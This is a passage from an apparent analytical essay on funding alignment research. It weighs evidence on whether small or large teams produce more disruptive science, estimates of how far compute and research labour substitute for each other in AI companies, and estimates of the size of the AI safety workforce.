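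Low returns to researchers wouldn't by themselves make compute the bigger constraint. Even if λ is only 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 41%. Compute is the bigger constraint only if doubling the number of chips would speed up progress by more than that.

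## Whether small teams open more new directions than large ones

A funder who wants new researchers to take up neglected problems also has to decide whether to group them into a few large teams or many small ones. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) is the best-known evidence for small teams. It found that small teams tend to start new lines of research, while large teams tend to build on existing ones. In October 2026, two Princeton researchers argued that this result was mostly an artefact of how the study measured new directions, and Wu and two colleagues replied the same month.

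### The disruption index

The dispute is about the disruption index, which Chu and Evans also used in their study of large fields. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it in 2017. It sorts later papers into three groups according to what they cite:

D = (f − b) / (f + b + r)

Here f is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and r is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The score lies between −1 and 1. It is based on the idea that people stop citing older work once a new paper replaces it, but keep citing it if the new paper only extends it. Researchers call papers with high scores disruptive and papers with negative scores developing.

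Suppose a new paper has two references, P and Q. Six later papers cite the new paper but neither P nor Q, two cite both the new paper and P, and two cite only Q. The index is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. If all eight papers that cite the new one had also cited P, the index would be (0 − 8) / 10 = −0.8.

An important paper can have a negative score. In 1995 physicists cooled sodium atoms until they formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted in the 1920s. The work earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics, but Wu and colleagues gave the paper a score of −0.58, because later authors who cite it almost always cite its predecessors too. A 1987 paper on self-organised criticality, which explains how systems such as sandpiles reach the brink of an avalanche by themselves, has a similar number of citations and a score of 0.86.

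### The 2019 study

Wu and colleagues collected 42 million journal articles, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For software, they treated copying another project's code as a citation. They could score only works with enough citation data, which left about 24 million articles, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects.

Disruption fell with each additional team member for articles, patents and software. Compared with work by one person, the average work by a team of 50 ranked 70 percentile points lower for disruption among articles, 30 lower among patents and 50 lower among software. Among single-author articles, 8.6% were in the top 5% for disruption, compared with 1.4% of ten-author articles. But ten-author articles were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited. Small teams drew more on old and unpopular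 work and waited longer for recognition.

To test whether people who work alone are simply more original, Wu and colleagues compared articles by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. Disruption still fell as the team grew. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they estimated that nearly two thirds of the effect remained in this comparison. The rest came from differences between scientists, who presumably do different kinds of science.

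Wu and colleagues found this pattern in about 90% of disciplines, but computer science and engineering were consistent exceptions. Their database contained only journal articles, while researchers in these fields publish mostly at conferences, so missing papers may explain the exceptions. Either way, the study is weak evidence about machine learning, where most alignment researchers publish.

Wu and colleagues also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. They suggest that reviewers may be cautious, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that a team with a grant may feel bound to its original plan. A funder who chooses small teams for their originality could therefore fail to get it.

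### How large the difference is

The percentile figures make the difference look bigger than it is. Nearly all papers have scores very close to zero, so a tiny change in score moves a paper past many others. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) analysed the raw scores of 7.8 million papers, accounting for each paper's number of references and citations. Papers by teams of 25 scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers by teams of two.

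Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, traced the reversal to the citation window, the period after publication in which citations count. Petersen and colleagues had used five years, and small teams' papers typically take longer than that to attract attention. When Lin, Li and Wu ran the same kind of analysis with longer windows, the advantage returned to small teams at about ten years. They also scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 with two windows, and large teams looked more disruptive after five years but small teams did after twenty.

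Leibel and Bornmann (2025), who had no earlier result of their own on team size to defend, analysed 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*. They ran all 320 combinations of the disputed choices, such as the citation window and the version of the disruption index. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of the analyses and significantly more disruptive in 38. Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the analyses they considered badly designed, including all those with a five-year window. Of the 60 that remained, 58 favoured small teams and none significantly favoured large ones.

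The effect was therefore consistent in direction but tiny. On average, papers by two authors scored about 5% of a standard deviation higher than papers by seven. The gap between the median author and an author at the 90th percentile was 30% of a standard deviation, so in this sample, who wrote a paper mattered about six times as much as whether it had two or seven authors. The papers came mostly from biology and medicine. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of work.

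### How a long reference list lowers the index

Huang and Xie (2026) argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that even the direction of the reported team-size effect was wrong. Their argument starts from how a paper's own references affect its disruption score.

Suppose the invented paper had also cited R, a famous work that 93 later papers cite. Three of these are among the six that cited the new paper alone, so they now count as citing both. The other 90 don't cite the new paper, so they join the two that cite only Q. The index falls from 0.4 to (3 − 5) / (3 + 5 + 92) = −0.02, though the paper's ideas and readers haven't changed. Each extra reference makes it more likely that a later paper citing the new one will also cite one of its references, which lowers the index. It also adds papers to the bottom of the fraction, which moves the index towards zero.

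Huang and Xie found the same pattern in 47 million papers. The average index fell steeply until papers had about 30 references, then levelled off near zero. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper gave and received almost unchanged. This removed any real information about which papers were disruptive, but about 85% of the decline remained.

Petersen and colleagues had found a related effect in the journal *PNAS*, which published some of its articles in a longer, online-only format between 2011 and 2015. These articles had 39% more references than the rest but similar numbers of authors and citations. Their scores were slightly closer to zero on average, and the longer reference lists accounted for all of the difference.

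If larger teams cite more work, they will tend to get lower scores whatever they discover. Huang and Xie found that larger teams do cite more overall, but the figures for individual decades are less clear.

| Decade | References, one author | References, four authors | References, ten or more authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24.7 | 20.1 | 22.3 |
| 1990s | 28.0 | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| 2000s | 32.9 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
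| 2010s | 35.8 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

In each of these decades, single-author papers had more references on average than four-author papers. The artefact could still exist, because the index is most sensitive to very short reference lists, and single authors write more papers with them. But the averages support this explanation less well than the overall trend suggests.

For their first correction, Huang and Xie deleted references at random from papers by two or more authors until every team size had the same mix of reference-list lengths as papers by one author. The recalculated index rose with team size for every citation window from two to 30 years.

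The deletions may have helped the larger teams, however. If a random deletion removes a paper's main predecessor from its reference list, later papers that cite both appear to cite only the newer paper, which raises its disruption score. A single author's paper with 20 references keeps its main predecessor, while a team's paper cut from 40 references to 20 has an even chance of losing it. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors count, and present the exercise as a check on the measure, not as evidence of what causes disruption.

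### Scoring one reference at a time

Their second correction was a new measure that calculates the index separately against each reference, as if it were the only one, and averages the results. In the invented example, the new paper scores 0.5 against P, 0.8 against Q and 0.02 against the famous R, which gives an average of 0.44. R no longer lowers the paper's score against the other two. On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The increase appears in all four broad areas of science that Huang and Xie examined and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

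To check the measure, they used six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that had won Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award in computer science. They calculated how often a randomly chosen breakthrough would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. With the new measure, this happened 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list. With the old index, it happened 26% to 79% of the time, and on two of the lists the rate was below the 50% expected by chance.

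Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, using the sodium condensate paper as an example. With newer citation data, they scored that paper at −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new measure. Another group had made the first such condensate, from rubidium atoms, shortly before. The sodium paper scored −0.59 against that group's paper, but +0.89 and +0.96 against two earlier papers on trapping atoms. The new measure gives every reference equal weight, so a few minor predecessors can outweigh the one a paper most clearly extends.

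The sodium paper is one of many such cases. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the old index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new measure. If the new measure is right, almost no Nobel-winning research mainly developed earlier ideas, which is hard to believe.

Lin and colleagues also show why the new measure produces so few negative scores. A paper can score below zero against a reference only if more than half of the papers that cite it also cite that reference. The reference therefore needs more than half as many citations as the paper. Most references in a typical list have far fewer citations than that, at least when the paper is famous. If the invented paper also cited nine obscure references that no later paper cites, it would get the maximum score of 1 against each, and its average would rise.

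| References of the invented paper | Old index | One-reference measure |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| P, Q and the famous R | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| P, Q, R and nine obscure papers | −0.02 | 0.86 |

A longer reference list can therefore distort either measure, since famous references lower the old index and obscure ones raise the new measure. Huang and Xie report that papers with more references tend to score higher on their measure, though they think this may reflect a real difference in how those papers relate to earlier work.

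The test on prizewinning papers doesn't show which measure is better, because committees reward both kinds of work. When Lin and colleagues ignored the minus signs on the old index, so that developing papers could also get high scores, its success rate with Nobel papers rose from 78% to 89%. That closed more than half of the gap with the new measure, which had a success rate of 97%.

Citation counts may explain some of the rest. Lin and colleagues calculate that any paper with far more citations than references will score close to 1, and prizewinning papers usually have a great many citations. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references alone doesn't identify the prizewinners, but the number of citations is a more likely alternative explanation. It could also account for some of the rise with team size, since larger teams' papers are more often highly cited.

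### Where the reply is narrower than the original claim

Lin and colleagues then used 9.4 million journal articles to compare papers with equal numbers of references. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, team papers were more likely than single-author papers to be in the lowest 5% on the old index, and the difference was especially large for teams of ten or more. This comparison requires no deletions, and it is good evidence against the view that reference lists explain why large teams do so much strongly developing work.

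This comparison doesn't show that small teams write strongly disruptive papers more often, which was the other half of the 2019 claim, because Lin and colleagues don't report the highest 5% of disruption scores. Suppose 8% of large teams' papers and 3% of single authors' papers are in the lowest 5%. Both groups could have the same share in the highest 5%, with a smaller share of large teams' papers in between.

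The two groups also disagree about how the old index relates to the number of references. Lin and colleagues found no consistent relation among papers with similar numbers of authors, while Huang and Xie found that the index falls steeply as the number of references rises, for every team size. Both used the OpenAlex database, so the results may differ because the groups selected different papers from it.

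Wu and colleagues reported in 2019 that Nobel-winning papers came disproportionately from small teams, but Huang and Xie calculate that these papers have 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for ordinary papers from the same fields and decades. A few papers with very long author lists can raise an average a great deal, so the typical prizewinning team may be smaller.

The evidence that large teams extend existing work is stronger than the evidence that small teams open new directions. The second claim now depends on which measure one trusts, and if Leibel and Bornmann are right, the difference between small and large teams is too slight to matter much.

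### What splitting a team would do

None of these studies assigned researchers to teams. Researchers choose collaborators to suit the project, and the kind of project, rather than the team's size, may make the result disruptive. A physicist may pursue a speculative idea alone because nobody else believes in it, then join a team of fifteen for an experiment that needs expensive equipment. Comparing the physicist's own papers controls for differences between people but not between projects. Splitting the experimental team into five teams of three wouldn't produce five speculative ideas, and it might leave no team able to run the experiment. Leibel and Bornmann add that team size varies between countries and institutions, some of which may also encourage risky research.

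The same difficulty affects the argument about references. People with a radically new idea may have little earlier work to cite. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of the 2005 paper that introduced the h-index, a measure of a scientist's citation record, which had only six references and launched a new line of research. If small teams have short reference lists because their ideas have fewer precedents, correcting for length removes part of the effect under study. But the correction is needed if large teams just have more authors adding their favourite papers. Citation data alone can't show which explanation is right, and Leibel and Bornmann kept analyses with and without the correction because they saw no good reason to prefer either.

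The studies also compare papers, while a funder pays for people. If two teams of six each finish a paper in the time one team of twelve needs, the funder gets two papers instead of one. Together, the two papers might open more new directions than the large team's paper, even if each is less disruptive. That advantage disappears if the small teams take twice as long. So Huang and Xie's results could be correct without implying that a funder should merge its small teams.

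### Why alignment papers can't settle it yet

Most of the alignment field's own papers are too recent to score reliably. Some papers need more than ten years to reach a stable score, and a paper from 2023 won't have ten years of citations until 2033. Huang and Xie left out everything published since 2020 because it had not had time to collect enough citations.

A shorter window would give an answer sooner, but Lin, Li and Wu's results suggest that it would make large teams look better than they are. With a longer one, funders would learn which teams had opened new directions long after they had to decide whom to fund. Citation databases also largely miss essays and forum posts, where much conceptual work on alignment appears.

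A funder could instead run an experiment, assigning new researchers at random to teams of three or nine, giving each person the same budget, and asking reviewers who don't know the team sizes to judge the work after two years. This trial would detect a large difference, but not one as small as Leibel and Bornmann found. Reliably detecting a gap of 5% of a standard deviation would take more than 6,000 papers from teams of each size, far more than any alignment funder could commission. If the difference is that small, though, funders should choose team sizes on practical grounds.

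### Grouping new alignment researchers

Two or three people are enough for theory or small-model experiments, but an experiment on a frontier model may need engineers, people to design the tests and a large allocation of chips. If a funder divides those chips among four teams, it might be that none of them can run the experiment. A shortage of compute is therefore a reason to keep some alignment teams large, even if small teams have better ideas.

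MATS found a shortage of leaders in its interviews. Four teams of three need four people who can choose a direction and supervise others, while one team of twelve may need only one or two. If small teams open more new directions, a field short of leaders can't take full advantage of them.

Where leaders are available, independent attempts are worth having whenever most directions fail, so the case for several separate teams doesn't depend on the disruption index. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, similarly said in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should act like venture capitalists and back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts".

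For opening new directions, it matters more that teams are disconnected from each other than that they are small. Four teams from the same fellowship, with mentors who share an agenda, could converge on versions of one idea, as Wen and colleagues' AI agents did. A funder can ask each team how its approach differs from the others and let a team change its plan when it finds a better idea. That flexibility might also prevent some of the conservatism that Wu and colleagues found in small teams with government grants.

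Alignment also needs work that develops existing ideas. Researchers have to repeat promising results and test whether a method that works on a small model still works on a large one. This work is unlikely to score well for disruption, but a company needs it before it can rely on the method. Owen-Smith, who helped to invent the index, told The Scientist that science needs big teams to strengthen existing ideas as well as small teams to take risks. For alignment, that could mean funding several small groups to look for new methods and keeping a larger group, with most of the chips, to test the best of them on frontier models.

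## Whether compute and research labour can replace each other

How far careful planning can make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The two conflicting estimates of σ for AI companies come from the same data and differ mainly in how they define the inputs.

### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists usually study this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

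Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is compute and L is research labour. The weight α, between zero and one, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one replaces the other, and it is σ in another form:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, and the formula adds them up. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches one and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. If ρ is a large negative number, σ is close to zero and output depends on whichever input is smaller, as it did for the group of 20 researchers with a fixed recipe.

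Whenever ρ is negative, adding labour to a fixed amount of compute can raise output only so far. Take equal weights and ρ = −0.2, and let compute, labour and output all start at 1. With compute fixed, output is

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 · L^(−0.2)]^(−5).

Doubling labour multiplies output by 1.4, a tenfold increase multiplies it by 2.8, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 6. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32, times its original level.

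Compute becomes the main constraint as the group adds labour. At the start, doubling either input raises output by 40%. Once the group has a hundred times as much labour, doubling labour again adds only 21%, while doubling compute adds 63%.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
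| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |

If labour increases tenfold, a ρ of −0.2 gives nearly the same result as a ρ of zero. The number of people in AI safety would take about ten years to grow tenfold at 25% a year. The ceiling matters if AI agents multiply research labour by thousands, which is why people who study automated AI research have done most of the work on this formula.

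### Why AI research may have a high ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research nonprofit, uses the formula to examine an objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. The objection is that testing new algorithms requires chips. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, Forethought estimates that progress could reach at most about 30 times today's pace, which corresponds to the 32 in the table.

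Estimates from the rest of the economy mostly imply tighter limits. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to 100. The Epoch AI researchers who raised the objection used a figure of about −0.4, for US manufacturing, which puts the ceiling near 6.

Forethought thinks AI research is less constrained than this and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It argues partly that the economic estimates don't fit the question. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation. Most of them also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and the estimates are closer to zero.

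The remaining arguments are specific to AI research. An AI researcher short of compute can run a smaller experiment, stop a failing one early, or work on improvements that need no large experiment, whereas a washing-machine factory can't make do with smaller washing machines. Progress continues as long as one of these options works. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. And the manufacturing estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher matched the best employee instead of the median one.

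A sceptic can answer that small experiments don't help if only those close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Forethought replies that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, but progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a hard limit for the world as a whole, but weaker evidence about a single company, which can keep up its number of near-frontier experiments by spending more.

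The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected a tighter limit. They thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, and that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. If "abundant" means practically unlimited, then with equal weights on compute and labour, a maximum speedup of 2 times implies a ρ of −1, and a maximum of 20 times implies a ρ of about −0.23. Both values are outside the range Forethought prefers.

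Forethought gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. A few months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year. These estimates are for different events, so they don't show whether Forethought had become more confident.

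Duplication would lower any of these ceilings. If λ is 0.5, a 32-fold rise in research effort speeds up progress only 5.7 times.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Nobody can observe σ directly, but what companies buy gives some indication of it. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

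Their method assumes that companies keep the cost of research as low as they can. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, such a company buys more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to the data, with a separate constant for each company. The slope, their estimate of σ, was 2.58, which means that compute and labour can easily replace each other and that there is no ceiling.

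They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

E = x · K/T

T is the compute the company uses to train its models, and x measures how far researchers can scale experiments down. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives the same result, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace near-frontier experiments at all.

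The same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose a company's chips become ten times cheaper per calculation while wages and staff numbers stay the same. The company buys 100 times as much compute, and its largest training runs also grow 100-fold. A tenfold change in relative prices has led to 100 times as much compute per researcher, so σ is 2 when measured by total compute. But each near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher, so σ is 0 when measured by their number.

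| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. That is true of the second column, but in the first the estimate falls from above one to 0.89, and below one output has a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting output, too high to matter for a long time.

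The near-frontier estimate depends on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments in their data constant, so once the calculation accounts for training compute, only headcount can vary with prices. They acknowledge that if the true ratio changed a lot, this estimate "could be badly wrong". Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs, though they defined training more narrowly. Using the wrong ratio would not harm the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

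Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ greatly. They also note that four companies over a few years are a small sample, and that much of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training runs. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, many of the wages are guesses from job adverts and salary websites, and the model treats every employee as equally good. Companies' hiring may affect wages as well as respond to them, though a check that used local wages gave similar results.

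### How much weight compute deserves

Which input matters more also depends on the weight α, so people who agree on σ can still disagree about it. The Cobb–Douglas function in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* gives compute a weight of 0.20. That figure comes from US statistics on research and development organisations, where employees' pay accounts for about 80% of value added.

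In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) looked at AI companies instead and estimated that compute makes up about two-thirds of their research spending, a weight that leads to the opposite answer.

| Weight on compute | Output after doubling compute | Output after doubling researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (research organisations in general) | 1.15 | 1.74 |
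| 0.67 (AI companies) | 1.59 | 1.26 |

The higher weight, two-thirds, is more plausible for frontier AI. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 and estimated that a firm using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as US research in science and engineering generally. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to AI research were above the level needed for an intelligence explosion. Allowing for fixed compute with a weight of two-thirds cut those returns to a third of their original size, and all of them fell below that level.

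A high weight on compute doesn't mean a company is short of it. If the company divides its budget well, the last dollar it spends on chips adds as much as the last dollar it spends on salaries. Doubling its compute raises output more than doubling its staff does, but costs twice as much. This reasoning doesn't apply to a safety team that can't set its own budget. OpenAI kept refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips, so the team may have been far from the best mix of chips and staff.

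### Models from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, although both are co-authors of the paper. They think nobody yet understands how people, AI systems and experimental compute combine in research, so they focus on a single quantity, how much a more capable model raises research productivity.

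Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. Shortages of experimental compute, human labour or data could push it down again. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and described the calculation as a very loose first draft.

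Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks how well AI agents can replace human researchers, rather than how well labour can replace experiments. In his model, agents can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited agents, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers, a is the share of tasks that agents can do, and σ now measures how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value he borrows from a model of AI automation because no estimate for research tasks exists. If agents can do half the tasks, the maximum is about six times what the people could do alone. If they can do 90%, it is about 370 times.

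The earlier calculation about human judgement, in which people keep 5% of the work and output rises at most twentyfold, assumes that σ is zero. If σ were 0.61, the limit would be more than 2,000-fold. For alignment, the twentyfold limit seems the safer assumption, because extra experiments are a poor replacement for sound judgement about what the results mean.

Tadepalli's simulations produce an intelligence explosion in 49% of cases, though he says this figure is not a probability. Learning the true value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty, while learning how fast AI becomes cheaper to run would remove 45%. But his model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process first.

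### Applying the formula to alignment

These estimates all concern AI capabilities research, and there seem to be none for alignment. The distinction between Whitfill and Wu's two versions is still useful, because each fits a different kind of alignment work.

Conceptual and mathematical work uses so little compute that compute's weight should be close to zero, whatever σ is. Small-model experiments resemble the raw-compute version, because researchers choose the model's size and their experiments don't cost more when frontier models grow. Equal weights for compute and labour seem reasonable here, since a MATS fellow's compute allowance is only slightly larger than the stipend. Frontier experiments fit the version in which σ is near zero, because they have to grow with the models they study.

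To see how much this matters, suppose the alignment field doubles both its researchers and its compute while frontier models come to need ten times as much compute. Output starts at 1 for each kind of work. The weights and elasticities are illustrative assumptions.

| Kind of work | Weight on compute | σ | Output after these changes | If researchers double again | If compute doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
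| Conceptual and mathematical | 0.05 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Small-model experiments | 0.5 | 2.58 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Frontier experiments | any | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Conceptual work is short of researchers, while frontier work is short of compute. Frontier output has fallen by 80% even though the field has twice as many chips as before. In small-model work neither input is a hard limit, so a funder should buy whichever adds more output per dollar. A small-model group that lost half its compute could keep up its output with 62% more researchers, but no number of researchers could make up the same loss for a frontier group.

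The boundary between the last two rows can move. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, x measures how far researchers can scale an experiment down. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but if it grew as fast as frontier models did, the number of useful experiments would depend only on the compute available, and frontier work would turn into small-model work. Alignment researchers raise x whenever they find a small version of a problem that used to need a large model, as they did with weak supervisors. But researchers can overestimate x. The method that gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4 had looked much better on small models. Some failures, such as breaking out of a sandbox, don't have a small version yet.

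If σ is low at first and rises only as people reorganise their work, a sudden supply of AI labour would help little in its first months. Forethought expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research within days or weeks. Reorganising alignment research could take longer if people still have to approve each change in how a company tests its models. That delay would be a serious problem if most of the work had to happen within a year.

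### How to measure it

Whitfill and Wu's method would be hard to apply to alignment teams, because many receive compute as a grant or allocation and never choose between chips and salaries at market prices. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, but note this would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

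That survey would show which input a team values more, and it would reveal a σ close to zero, but it would be much worse at distinguishing larger values of σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.47 if σ is 2.58, and few managers can guess that precisely. The gap would be wider if the survey asked about ten times the researchers, which would multiply output by 1.8 and 4.6 respectively.

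Cunningham and colleagues also suggest running the experiment with AI agents in place of human researchers. Alignment is well suited to this because agents like those of Chen and colleagues can already run some alignment experiments cheaply. A funder could give teams of agents compute budgets that differ a hundredfold and compare how much progress each team makes, although the result would apply only to problems that a program can score.

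## What growth in the alignment field has produced so far

The field's growth is a rougher test of what extra researchers produce. From 2022 to 2025, the estimated number of people doing technical work at AI safety organisations doubled, while the number of safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose more than fifteenfold. Both figures cover all AI safety research, of which alignment is only a part.

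### How many people work on AI safety

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that AI safety organisations had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each one person's full working time) doing technical work and 500 doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He searched for organisations online, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and research output, and made what he calls an intuitive guess of its FTEs. He listed 70 technical organisations and estimated that those still active in 2025 had 604 FTEs.

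Part of the doubling from 300 to 600 FTEs comes from a wider search for organisations. The organisations on the new list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs at their latest known sizes, compared with the 300 McAleese originally estimated for that year. Growth from 386 to 604 in three years is 16% a year, compared with 26% for growth from 300 to 600. McAleese fitted a curve to the years since 2010 and got 21%.

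McAleese's curve assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, so it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company was founded. That makes the early totals too high and the estimated growth too slow. When a reader recalled at most 30 people in the field in 2015, McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Another reader thought capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, safety researchers are a shrinking share of all AI researchers on any of these estimates of the safety field's growth.

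The apparent fivefold rise in non-technical work is even less reliable. About 290 of the 489 FTEs on the non-technical list are at organisations that existed in 2022, when McAleese put the whole non-technical field at 100. Some of those organisations have grown since, but the 2022 count left many of them out.

### Who the headcount leaves out

An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. The count omitted the many university researchers who work on safety without belonging to one, as well as people who split their time between alignment and ordinary language-model research. McAleese accepted this criticism.

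The technical list includes only one group in China, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or under 2% of the total. Yet Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* found Chinese authors on 12% of safety articles and 20% of the most-cited ones. Even those shares may be too low, because the study leaves out articles without an English title or abstract.

McAleese's count also seems to leave out fellows. It lists MATS at 20 FTEs, although the programme made 126 offers for summer 2026 alone. If research fellowships produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 and each works full time for three months, they supply 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as his whole technical count.

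Readers also doubted the figures for the AI companies, which were 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. OpenAI's Superalignment team alone had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in 2024. McAleese had tried to count only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and he said he might have underestimated companies that were growing fast.

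McAleese's count is also too high in places. It put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 non-technical FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The technical list also includes organisations such as MATS and Constellation that mainly train or host other researchers.

One reader tried to estimate the net error in McAleese's count from his revisions. The new count had more than doubled the figure for 2016, which suggested that he kept finding people who had been in the field for years. Assuming this pattern would continue, the reader inferred that the true technical total was 50% to 100% higher than the estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that he had also changed his assumption about how organisations grow, which accounts for some of the revision. A total of around 1,000 is still plausible, given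 how many academics he missed.

No comparable count of the whole field seems to exist for 2026. Growing at 21% a year, McAleese's technical total would have reached about 730 by September. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) makes a rough estimate of safety staff at the leading companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts the number of safety staff at about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI.

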